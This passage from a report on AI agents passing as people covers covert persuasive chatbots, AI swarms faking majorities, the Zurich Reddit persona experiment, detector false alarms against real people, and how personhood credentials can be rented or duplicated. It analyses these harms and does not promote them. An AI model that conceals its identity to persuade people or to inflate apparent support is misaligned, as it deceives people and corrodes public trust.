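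Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the chatbot the same and found that revealing its purpose halved its persuasive effect. Together, the two experiments suggest that hiding a chatbot's purpose makes a given conversation more persuasive but limits how often and how forcefully the chatbot can argue. Users found even the restrained chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment slightly more biased than the ordinary one.

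All the participants in that experiment knew they were using a chatbot, so its reassuring result may not apply to agents that pass as people. An assistant has to wait for its user to bring up the economy, but an agent with an account on Change My View can choose posts by people who have asked for an argument. It can then argue openly, at length and on topic, while hiding only that it is an AI.

### False crowds

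Agents can make a view look more popular than it is, and how many that takes depends on how many people really hold it. If a share $s$ of the people in a discussion support a view, and agents that all support it make up a share $a$ of the accounts, the support that readers see is

$$\text{visible support} = a + (1-a)\,s$$

If 40% of people support a view and every agent posing as a person supports it too, the agents create a false majority once they make up more than one in six accounts. If they make up only 1% of accounts, visible support rises to 40.6%. An operator therefore gains most by concentrating agents in a few discussions, and a false majority can form in one of them even if agents are a small share of accounts across the platform.

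AI agents that pass as people can make a view seem to have more supporters than it does. This harm depends almost entirely on hidden identity, because readers wouldn't count labelled agents as supporters. People who each run several accounts can create the same false impression without AI.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns that AI could make influence campaigns far larger and harder to detect. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older botnets were often detectable because they posted similar things at similar times, which these agents could avoid. The researchers fear that swarms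 could make a fringe view look like a consensus, harass critics until they withdraw from public life, and fill the web with text that later AI models learn from.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possible rather than established, and none of the past campaigns they cite was a swarm. People ran the Russian operation on Twitter during the 2016 US election. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. The more recent pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites, but few people visit them. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the crawlers that collect training data, so it can work without anyone mistaking an agent for a person.

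The evidence is better for parts of a swarm than for a whole one. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. The Zurich experiment showed that one team could run 34 false personas for months. But those accounts hardly ever appeared together, since the 1,532 released comments came from 1,515 discussions. They didn't back one another up or create a false majority, and a person approved each comment.

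The Russian result is some reason to doubt that a swarm would change many minds, because a campaign has to reach people who don't already agree with it. AI makes posts cheaper to produce but doesn't give readers more time to read them. A swarm could still matter in a small setting such as a local planning debate, where 20 convincing fake supporters may be enough to look like public opinion.

### Loss of trust

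An AI agent that nobody notices leaves people's trust in one another intact, at least for a while, but that trust suffers when they find out or begin to suspect. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, on the Zurich experiment. She asked whether people on Change My View would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. Answering that would require comparing how people used the forum before and after they learned of the experiment.

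Velez and colleagues measured how people react to a chatbot that is covertly trying to persuade them. Its users trusted it about as much as users of an ordinary chatbot trusted theirs, but they were 0.11 standard deviations (0.14 points on a five-point scale) less willing to keep using it. This effect is small, but the users knew the chatbot was an AI. Discovering that a friend or a fellow survivor never existed could hurt people far more.

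Better detection can add to this kind of harm, because each exposed agent gives people another reason to doubt the accounts that remain. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may want to be caught, since exposure can cause as much confusion as a successful deception. Disclosing an agent at the start would avoid the shock of discovery, but this depends on the operator being willing to disclose it. People who have learned to expect hidden agents may also suspect one another of being agents, as some of Yan's participants did even without a warning.

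## The harm done when a person is taken for a machine

The harm to a person mistaken for a machine ranges from a few seconds spent solving a puzzle to the loss of a business. The person may also lose an account, a payment, a place on a prize list or an argument. Researchers have measured how often text detectors make this error, but platforms rarely publish how often they suspend real people as bots.

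### Suspended accounts

On 28 November 2026 the software developer Noah Dunnagan reported that Google had disabled his account, which cut him off from his email, his photos and Google's coding tool Antigravity. Google told him the account "might have been created by a computer program or a bot", according to Ammon News' *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google called the ban "a mistake on our part". The company blamed automated systems that look for hijacked or abused accounts, and said they produce false positives in rare cases, but gave no rate. Dunnagan got his account back within a day, but by then millions of people had seen his post and staff at Google DeepMind had noticed it, while most people in his position have only an appeal form.

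An error does more harm when other services depend on the account. The same weekend, another developer, Ed Andersen, said that Google froze his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and then his YouTube earnings. Andersen didn't say that Google had taken him for a bot, but a person mistaken for one could lose connected services in the same way.

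X made a much larger mistake in March 2026, when a new spam filter misclassified accounts for about 12 hours. *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026) reports that users around the world lost their accounts, including some who said they had only browsed, liked and reposted. A month earlier, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, had warned that X might suspend any account operated without a human tapping on the screen, along with associated accounts, according to PiunikaWeb. Taken literally, that rule would cover someone who controls a phone by voice because they can't tap.

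Even a short suspension can cause harm after it ends. Meta restored the No Kings account after about 90 minutes, but Legum reports that the coalition couldn't post anything new until after 5 p.m., more than three and a half hours after the account went offline. The coalition lost most of an afternoon it had planned to spend encouraging people to vote early in the midterm elections.

Many of the largest waves of wrongful bans had nothing to do with bots. Software looking for forbidden content wrongly banned around 8,200 accounts on Discord (Washenko, *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, 2026) and thousands on Instagram (OECD, *Instagram AI Moderation Triggers Mass Account Bans and User Outcry*, 2025). These cases don't measure how often platforms mistake people for machines, but they show how a wrongful ban can harm someone. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is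 deleting accounts* (2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deleted her accounts, and an automated system rejected her appeal.

### Survey participants, writers and students

A survey company may leave a participant unpaid if it takes them for an agent. Zhang and colleagues combined five tests, which together flagged 2.4% of people whom the researchers had watched answer in person. If a company rejected everyone who failed such tests, an honest participant could expect two or three rejections in every 100 surveys. Those rejections can also exclude the participant from later work, because many studies, like Gordon's, admit only people with high approval ratings from earlier work.

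Writers can lose much more from a single accusation. In September 2026 an anonymous account on X used the detector Pangram to claim that AI had written almost all of a bestselling novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien. The Goncourt Academy soon removed the book from the shortlist for France's most prestigious literary prize, according to Cordingley (2026), in *Ghostwriting or Genius?*. Orélien denies using AI, and nobody has established who is right, so the case may not be a false alarm. But anyone can run hundreds of novels through a detector and publicise only the ones it flags. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, 400 novels by people would yield about two false accusations.

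*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Some of the accused may have used AI, so the 10% isn't a measured false-alarm rate, but the difference between groups would still need explaining.

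Suspicion can do harm even when nobody makes an accusation. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at an American public policy school to rate essays and guess which ones AI had written. The officers did better than chance, with an AUC of 0.70, but about a third of the essays they thought were probably AI-written were human-written according to the detector GPTZero. They gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and GPTZero's verdict. Once the analysis included suspicion, GPTZero's verdict made no detectable difference to the ratings. An applicant who merely sounds like a chatbot would apparently be marked down as much as one who used it. The experiment did not affect anyone's admission, but the same officers read real applications.

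### Writing in a second language

The best-known evidence of unequal error rates comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students wrote for the TOEFL, a test of English, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays as AI-written, compared with 5.1% of the Americans'.

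People tend to use simpler words and sentences in a second language, which makes their writing more predictable, according to The Markup's *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* (2023). Many of the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI. Liang's team tested this explanation by having ChatGPT reword essays. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after it simplified them, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

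Newer detectors do better, but some still wrongly flag second-language writers more often. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran the commercial detector Plagramme on the same essays, and it flagged 23.1% of the Chinese students' essays and none of the Americans'. Suppose AI wrote a fifth of the essays in each group and a detector catches 90% of those. If it also wrongly flags 23.1% of the human-written essays by second-language writers and 1% of those by the others, its flags are right 49% of the time for the first group and 96% for the second. A teacher who acted on every flag would accuse about as many innocent second-language writers as guilty ones.

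Detectors don't always wrongly flag non-native writers more often than native ones. In Czech, Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by learners and 1% of those by native schoolchildren, a difference that could easily be chance. Learners of Czech make many grammatical errors, which make their writing less predictable despite their small vocabulary. Isley and colleagues also found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than Americans. It flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, although the researchers counted only GPTZero's high-confidence verdicts. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* mentions a study with no false alarms on 160 genuine student assignments, which is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 2%.

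Whether a person's writing is mistaken for a machine's can depend more on the detector than on anything about the writer. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by people writing in a second language. The table shows results for seven of them on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the study treated as human-written, before and after a professional editor corrected the English.

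| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Better English made MAGE less likely to flag writers but made LastDE+ and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag them. The researchers used each detector without adjusting it, so some of the extreme rates may reflect badly chosen thresholds. They also did not test native English writers for comparison, and one of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

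With current commercial detectors, a student who polishes an essay with ChatGPT to avoid a false accusation will probably make an accusation more likely, though the 2023 study might have suggested otherwise. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Whether such a flag is an error depends on the rules, since many institutions allow help with language. But people writing in a second language need that help more, so they will set off these detectors more often even if the detectors treat identical texts identically.

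### Disability, privacy tools and unusual habits

Autistic people have reported that teachers and colleagues mistake their writing for AI. Chambers and Kelley tested whether a detector would flag autistic people's writing more often, using about 60,000 Reddit posts and a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When the researchers cut every post to 300 words to remove the effect of length, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically reliable but amounts to only about five more flagged posts per 1,000. The detector was built for a much older language model, and the researchers couldn't confirm who was autistic or rule out that AI had written some of the posts.

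For some disabled people, the error rate of a website's test is close to 100%. A blind person can't solve a picture puzzle, and someone who is also deaf can't use an audio version either. The average error rate across all human visitors barely reflects this. If 500 of a site's 100,000 human visitors are blind and the site offers only picture puzzles, the test stops all 500 but its overall false-alarm rate rises by only half a percentage point.

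Privacy tools delete the records that would identify a returning visitor, conceal details of the browser, or send traffic through an address that many strangers share. The website then has less evidence that the visitor is an ordinary person, and may count the behaviour of others at a shared address against the visitor.

Heavy or unusual use can look automated too. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a post on Google's developer forum, vrbarros wondered whether keeping several chat sessions open had triggered a suspension after a few hours of use. A reply said that Google was rolling out an automated reversal for all affected accounts. It didn't confirm the cause, and vrbarros had also installed a browser extension that tracked usage limits.

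### "Bot" as an accusation

People also call one another bots without believing it. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a study of accusations on Twitter, concluded that users mainly used the word to deny that the people they were talking to were human. It cites Wischnewski and colleagues, who suggested that people who know about social bots may use the term to discredit accounts they disagree with.

A platform that treats accusations of being a bot as evidence will suspend people for being unpopular. In La Gatta's experiment, several reports about one account were stronger evidence than a single report, but this holds only if the people reporting became suspicious independently. Fifty political opponents who organise a campaign against someone provide no more evidence than one of them would.

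False accusations can also protect the accuser. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain from public awareness of convincing fakes, which lets them dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally, although thousands of people had been there. The same tactic works against a witness or critic known only through an online account. The accusation becomes more believable as agents become more common, because a reader who can't tell agents from people must rely mostly on the base rate.

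### Why most false alarms go uncounted

People whom software mistakes for bots often never find out. A website may fail to load, a post may reach fewer readers, or a survey may end early, all of which have many other possible causes. Applicants rejected because admissions officers suspect that AI wrote their essays receive the same letter as other rejected applicants.

People who find out that a platform took them for bots have to appeal successfully before the platform can count the error. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends 10,000 people, half learn the reason, a fifth of those appeal, and half of the appeals succeed. The platform would record 500 errors, or one in 20. It would record even fewer if it used the same faulty software to decide the appeals. PiunikaWeb mentions a user who said that an account with 249,000 followers had been suspended from X for more than four months. X counts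 such a suspension as correct until it reverses the decision.

Companies that sell detection seldom publish a false-alarm rate. News reports show that the error happens and how bad it can be, but not how often it happens, because they mostly cover people with a large audience or a remarkable story.

### How sure a platform should be

Whether to act on a flag depends on how bad each error is. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged party is an agent, $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_m$ the cost of a missed agent. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_f$, because it does harm only if the party is a person. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_m$. Acting is therefore better when $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f$, or

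$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a wrongful ban is 20 times as bad as a missed agent, a ban is justified only when the probability that the account is an agent is at least 20/21, or about 95%. The example test from the start catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people. When agents make 1% of visits, only 32% of its flags are right, which is far too low to justify banning every flagged account. When agents make 30% of visits, 95.3% of its flags are right, which is just enough. To reach the threshold when agents make 1% of visits, a test with the same catch rate would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.05% of people. A platform could still ban the accounts with the highest scores, because the 32% is an average over all flagged accounts and those accounts may be above the threshold.

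A milder response needs less certainty. The costs in this table are illustrative, with a missed agent counted as 1:

| Response to a flag | Cost to a wrongly flagged person | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 20 | 95% |
| Suspension lifted within a day | 2 | 67% |
| Code sent to a phone | 0.1 | 9% |
| A few seconds' wait | 0.01 | 1% |

Platforms are moving in this direction. X has a liveness check, and Google says it is greatly expanding text-message checks so that more people can resolve a suspension themselves.

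These low thresholds assume that people pass the check and agents fail it. If the check stops only a share $k$ of agents, and costs a person $C_e$ on average, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{C_e}{C_e + k\,C_m}$$

The average cost $C_e$ has to include what happens to people who fail. In the spatial-puzzle tests described earlier, people failed 5.9% of the time and GPT-6 Astra failed 25.9%. If the cost to a person is 0.1 for solving a puzzle and 20 for being permanently banned after failing it, $C_e$ is 0.1 + 0.059 × 20, or 1.28, and the threshold is 83%. If a human reviewer instead reinstates people within a day, $C_e$ falls to about 0.22 and the threshold to 46%. An extra check is therefore a mild response only if people who fail it have another way to get through.

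The formula doesn't settle how much harm each kind of error does, and people disagree about it. Google compares its systems to a bank's fraud monitoring. A bank's customers generally accept some blocked payments because an undetected thief could empty their accounts. Andersen argues that Google should block only the service with the problem, which would make each false alarm less harmful. Google replies that it already does this, after a warning, for misuse of Gemini or Antigravity, but Dunnagan's suspension came from the hijacking protections, which can lock someone out of everything.

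The harm can also extend to people other than the account's owner. The campaign group Common Cause called the No Kings suspension "an alarming act of corporate censorship", since it interrupted an effort to mobilise voters. In a survey, by contrast, a researcher loses very little by discarding an honest response but may publish a false result by keeping an agent's. The participant whose honest response is discarded goes unpaid, and so would weigh the two errors differently.

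Meta's claim that its AI makes fewer mistakes than people doesn't resolve such disputes, because a total count of mistakes gives a wrongful ban the same weight as a missed violation. Companies also have reason to set the threshold for a ban too low. If a wrongful ban does 20 units of harm to the user but only 1 to the company in lost business, and a missed agent also does the company 1 unit of harm, the company does best by banning any account that is more likely than not to be an agent. Near that threshold, almost half of the accounts it bans would belong to people.

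## Personhood credentials and their own error rates

A personhood credential shows that a person once obtained it, but not that a person is using it now. Credential systems, like detectors, let some agents through and reject some people, but their errors arise when people enrol and when credentials change hands.

### From enrolment to use

Adler and colleagues separate enrolling for a credential from using it. At enrolment, an issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential from it. In the version they sketch, the applicant then generates two linked numbers, a public key and a private key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys, and the applicant keeps the private key secret. An issuer that relies on tax numbers can record that a number has been used without recording which key was registered with it, but it must also ensure that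 the time of enrolment does not reveal the link.

When a website asks for proof, the holder's device shows that it has the private key for some public key on the list, without revealing which one. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true while disclosing nothing else.

A forum that allows one account per person also has to notice when a holder signs up twice. The device therefore computes a pseudonym from the credential and the website's identity:

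$$\text{pseudonym} = F(\text{credential},\ \text{website})$$

A personhood credential gives its holder an unrelated pseudonym at each website, and nobody can feasibly work out the credential from a pseudonym. The same credential always gives the same pseudonym at a given site, so the site can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. Two sites can't tell from the pseudonyms that they share a visitor, even if they pool their records with the issuer's. Credentials also expire, or holders have to show periodically that they are still the person who enrolled, which limits how long a stolen credential keeps working.

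*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the security and privacy that a personhood credential system should provide, and gives efficient constructions that achieve both. It adds a second type of credential, which people issue to one another to record real-world contact and reputation. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration of both types. Companies, universities or communities would issue the first type, each confirming that the holder is unique within its own ecosystem, so someone with a job and a university place could hold two. The cryptography protects a credential once it is issued, but can't correct an issuer's mistake about the applicant.

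### Three ways to check an applicant

An issuer can rely on official documents, the applicant's physical traits or people who know the applicant. Documents work best when they are hard to get twice, as passports are. But Adler and colleagues cite a figure of about 850 million people who have no official identification, and an issuer that requires it excludes them.

An issuer that accepts photos of documents can also be fooled. AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and criminals sell photos of real people holding up their passports. Genuine documents also leak, as McConvey (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*. The chip in a modern passport is much harder to fake because it contains data that the issuing state has signed cryptographically, and a photo of the passport doesn't include that signature.

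*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using the digital identity wallets that every EU member state must offer residents for free by December 2026. Each wallet holds identity data that is unique within that state. An issuer would check the wallet once per period, without asking for a name, and sign a limited number of anonymous tokens. It would sign them without seeing them, so it couldn't recognise one later. The person's browser would spend one token per session at each website that asks.

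Biometric issuers don't need to exclude people without identity documents, since nearly everyone has a face, fingerprints or irises, but they do need to reach the people they enroll. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but proving that the user is a unique human requires a visit to an Orb, the company's iris scanner, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

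With social vouching, existing members confirm that they know the applicant. The first members have to qualify in some other way, such as by meeting in person. Vouching is good evidence that an applicant exists but poor evidence that they don't already have a credential, because a person with separate circles of friends may get one through each. It also fails people who know few members. Adler and colleagues suggest adding a simple biometric check, though that may put off people who chose vouching to avoid biometrics.

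### How often iris checks err

Biometric uniqueness checks have the best-documented error rates. The issuer compares each applicant's irises with those of everyone already enrolled. It wrongly refuses a newcomer whose irises happen to match someone else's, and it gives a second credential to an enrolled person whose new scan doesn't match their earlier one.

Let $f$ be the chance of a false match in one comparison and $N$ the number of people enrolled. If the comparisons are independent, a newcomer's chance of a wrongful refusal is

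$$1-(1-f)^N \approx N f$$

when $Nf$ is small. By its own count, World has verified about 18 million people, as Porcelli reports. At that size, a false-match rate of one in a billion would wrongly refuse 1.8% of newcomers, and a rate of one in a trillion would refuse 0.0018%. Earlier applicants faced fewer comparisons, so the total number refused on the way to 18 million is about $N^2f/2$. That is 162,000 people at the first rate and 162 at the second.

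WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of an older white paper from World, gives error rates per eye for three systems. In results from John Daugman, a pioneer of iris recognition, the system made 1.1 false matches per 10 million comparisons and missed 0.014% of true matches. Software from the Japanese company NEC made 0.1 false matches per 10 million comparisons but missed 4.5% of true matches. World's cautious early estimate for outdoor scanning was 10 false matches per 10 million comparisons, with 0.5% of true matches missed.

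An issuer can treat an applicant as a duplicate if either eye matches an enrolled person, or only if both do. The table shows the results of both rules at the published rates with 18 million people enrolled, assuming that matching errors for a person's two eyes are independent.

| System | Newcomers refused, either eye | Newcomers refused, both eyes | Repeat applicants missed, either eye | Repeat applicants missed, both eyes |
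|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daugman's results | 98% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| NEC | 30% | under 0.0001% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| World's early estimate | nearly 100% | 0.0018% | 0.0025% | 1.0% |

The white paper concludes that the either-eye rule would stop working after a few million users and that enrolling billions requires matches on both eyes. It reports that World's own algorithm performs close to Daugman's results. If that is right, iris matching now wrongly rejects almost no newcomers and gives a second credential to about three in 10,000 people who try to get one.

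Independent tests show higher rates. In 2018, NIST, the US standards institute, found that the best identification software would miss 1 in 150 enrolled people at a threshold that wrongly matched 1 in 1,000 others. Biometric Update's *As iris biometrics takes on greater prominence Neurotechnology touts NIST results* describes an algorithm that missed 1.07% of people with one eye and 0.33% with both, when it wrongly matched 1% of others. If the two eyes failed independently, using both would have cut the misses to roughly 0.01%. In an earlier NIST test, adding a second eye only halved the misses. Problems that spoil the image of one eye probably often affect the other too, so the table likely understates how many repeat applicants are missed under the either-eye rule.

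World's error rates may still be lower than those in the NIST tests, because the Orb's images, according to the white paper, have more than ten times the resolution of a typical scanner's. But the company's test data can't confirm rates as low as one in a trillion. Worldcoin's *IRIS PERFORMANCE CARD*, published under the project's former name, describes a dataset with about 2.6 million comparisons between images of 98 subjects, mostly paid participants. Those 98 people form only 4,753 different pairs, so most of the comparisons repeat the same pairs.

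The product $Nf$ also assumes that the issuer never changes its threshold. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* calls multiplying a quoted false-match rate by the size of the database a common error, because iris systems require a closer match as the database grows. Tightening the threshold reduces false matches so sharply that a tiny adjustment is enough for a national database. *Quick Primer*, a short guide to the method, adds that NIST confirmed the predicted false-match rates in a trillion comparisons. However, a stricter threshold also misses more repeat applicants.

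Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* warns that alcohol and eye disorders can make iris scans less accurate and cause false rejections. An eye that no longer matches its earlier scan causes a rejection when the scan is used to log in, but in a uniqueness check it lets someone trying to enrol twice get a second credential.

None of these rates covers fake eyes. A convincing artificial iris that matches nobody would pass the uniqueness check. WorldDAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale* says that false acceptance depends largely on how well the Orb detects attempts to deceive it. This detection is a separate test with its own error rates.

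### Credentials in the wrong hands

Even an honest issuer with perfect scanners would not know who uses a credential after enrolment. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that credential-based limits hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credentials and automated agents can't generate them. According to Porcelli, "puppeteers" ended up renting users' keys on Idena, a system that verified humans by having them take tests at the same time.

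Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" on services that don't limit how often a credential can be used. People would verify accounts and hand them to AI agents, much as paid workers solve CAPTCHAs for bots today. A limit of one account per credential makes this more expensive. The Zurich researchers would have needed 34 credentials, one for each of their accounts on Change My View.

Adler and colleagues also argue that people with only one credential have more to lose by selling it, but this is less true of renting it out. Someone who never uses a dating site loses nothing by renting out their place on it. Each site sees a different pseudonym to protect the holder's privacy, so a ban there won't carry over to other sites. In Porcelli's design, too, nobody can trace a rented token to the person who sold it.

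What remains is the cap on numbers. If a website accepts several issuers, and issuer $i$ gives each person $k_i$ tokens per period, one person can appear there as at most

$$\sum_i k_i$$

different visitors. Porcelli acknowledges that today's EU wallets can't enforce this. An issuer counts tokens by the pseudonym that a wallet creates for it, and users can delete that pseudonym and create another. Someone who does this 20 times gets 20 times the allowance. The EU's plans include a limit on pseudonyms, but no wallet yet has one.

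Lost phones can also lead to duplicate credentials. An issuer that stores nothing about its holders protects their privacy, but when someone reports a loss, it can't tell which credential to cancel. If it issues a replacement anyway, the old one keeps working for whoever has it, but refusing would lock out a real person. Short expiry dates reduce both problems but make everybody renew more often.

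A holder who willingly lets an agent use their account is harder to stop, since the credential is valid and in the right person's possession. Porcelli deliberately allows this as long as the agent stays within its owner's quota, and notes that websites can't distinguish a page fetched by a person from one fetched by that person's program. This may not be an error for a shop, but for a survey it is a missed agent, and the credential catches none of these agents.

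Adler and colleagues suggest that a dating site that bans agents would have to look for signs such as an account that is active at all hours. The site would then be relying on detection again. The credential would still limit a fraudster to one profile instead of hundreds, which helps more against crowds of fake profiles than against a patient scammer running a single romance scam.

### What World, Reddit and X have deployed

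World has verified 18 million people, about one in every 450 alive. The figure counts enrolments, so it doesn't show how many people still control their credentials or how often they use them.

On 18 October 2026, World's tool for proving that participants in Zoom calls are human became generally available to business customers. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that World is offering to put Orbs in clients' offices and names five early partners: Bain Capital, OpenExchange, Outtake, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. Bain Capital's crypto arm and Pantera had bought WLD, World's cryptocurrency, so their participation is weaker evidence of demand than adoption by firms with no stake in the project.

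According to Adler and colleagues, by August 2024 authorities in several countries had investigated Worldcoin or restricted its data collection, in some cases because they believed it broke local law. Some had since lifted their restrictions.

Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that Reddit demands proof of a human user only from accounts that it suspects of being automated. X's liveness check works the same way. An account is stopped only if it is flagged and then fails the proof, so the rates of the two steps multiply. Suppose a detector flags 60% of agents and 2% of people, and the proof then stops 90% of the flagged agents and 10% of the flagged people. Together, the two steps stop 54% of agents and 0.2% of people, and 98% of people are never asked for proof.

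The weakness is that an agent the detector misses never faces the second check, however good that check is. Novaknown describes how a company could buy an old account and post what looks like a satisfied customer's review. At two cents per upvote, about 40 cents would buy enough upvotes to move the post into the range that chatbots quote. A detector is likely to pass an old account with a plausible history.

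Reddit also plans to make everyone log in before they can read the site. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, cited unauthorised scraping and automated traffic as a key reason, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). A login lets Reddit limit and ban accounts, but agents can log in too, so a login doesn't prove personhood.

### Exclusion, surveillance and power

Every credential scheme shuts out some real people. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that, besides the 850 million people without official identification, about 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use for online transactions. They say refugees are likely to have trouble getting or keeping a credential, and older people are likely to find frequent checks frustrating. They respond that websites should use credentials for optional extras rather than basic access, and that a new issuer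 could reach people whom existing identity systems miss. The first suggestion works for a profile badge, but it doesn't help with a public consultation that counts only verified responses, because someone without a credential loses their say.

If verified accounts become normal, readers may dismiss everyone else as a bot, and a hostile government could discredit its critics by denying them credentials. But a credential can also protect someone from being falsely accused of being a bot. Adler and colleagues imagine a man who lost his fluent speech and now talks through an AI voice. Companies that filter out AI callers keep rejecting him. Better voice detection wouldn't help, because the voice really is artificial, but a credential proving that he is a person would.

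Defenders of credentials compare their surveillance risks with those of the checks that websites would otherwise use. Porcelli cites a study of US states that require websites to verify visitors' ages. One company serves more than 60% of the sites that verify ages, and it often requires a photo of the visitor's face, a government ID and the name of the site being accessed. A credential of the kind Adler and colleagues describe reveals none of these to the website. Forrester reports that World says the Orb encrypts its data, sends them to the user's phone and then permanently deletes its own copy. Outsiders can't easily verify what such a device does. World has published its hardware designs, which Adler and colleagues say increases transparency but doesn't fully settle whether a given device has hidden access.

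The privacy guarantee also covers only the credential, so websites can still recognise visitors by their browser or network address. In Porcelli's design, a state that ran the issuer would know who had enrolled and how often they collected tokens, though not what they read. Consent may also be doubtful if the Orb is in an employer's office and the employer wants staff to use it.

Adler and colleagues concede most to the objection that personhood credentials concentrate power. In Porcelli's scheme, for example, a state can cut someone off by revoking their identity data, although tokens already issued remain valid until the end of the period. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers as a remedy, but this loosens the limit per person, since someone with credentials from three issuers may open three accounts. They consider three accounts per person much better than 100, which is true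 for stopping mass manipulation.

But each extra issuer might be careless or corrupt. A dishonest issuer can create credentials for people who don't exist, and every website that trusts the issuer will admit agents with those credentials until it stops accepting them. Adding issuers therefore protects people from exclusion but increases the number of missed agents.

### When a credential is worth its cost

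A website choosing between a detector and a compulsory credential can compare the harm from both errors. Let $g$ be the share of real people who can't or won't show a credential, and $r$ the share of agents that get in with one. With the detector's catch rate $c$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the base rate $b$, and the costs $C_f$ of a false alarm and $C_m$ of a missed agent, the expected harm per visitor is

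$$\text{detector: } (1-b)\,f\,C_f + b\,(1-c)\,C_m$$

$$\text{credential: } (1-b)\,g\,C_f + b\,r\,C_m$$

The credential does less harm when

$$1-c \;>\; r + \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{C_f}{C_m}\,(g-f)$$

A credential outperforms a detector only if it stops enough additional agents to make up for the additional people it turns away. In a hypothetical case, the detector wrongly flags 2% of people, the credential excludes 5%, and 10% of agents obtain a credential.

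| Agents among visitors | Harm of a missed agent, relative to a false alarm | Credential is better if the detector catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | equal | never better |
| 1% | 20 times | under 75% |
| 30% | equal | under 83% |
| 30% | 20 times | under 90% |

In the first row, the credential does worse than even a detector that catches no agents, because it excludes many more people than there are agents to stop. An online vote or a survey may resemble the second or fourth row, since a few fake participants can spoil the result. These thresholds don't account for the time people spend enrolling or any loss of privacy, both of which count against the credential.

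Zhang's five survey tests caught every commercial agent given simple instructions and flagged 2.4% of people. Both error rates are lower than this hypothetical credential's. But the tests almost never caught the agent whose designer knew them, and against that agent the credential would do better in every row but the first. The credential would also do better than a single spatial puzzle of the kind described earlier, which stops 5.9% of people and lets GPT-6 Astra through 74% of the time.

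Far more than the assumed 5% of people lack World's credential today. The EU's wallets could come closer to 5% among European residents, but websites would still need another way to admit visitors from elsewhere.

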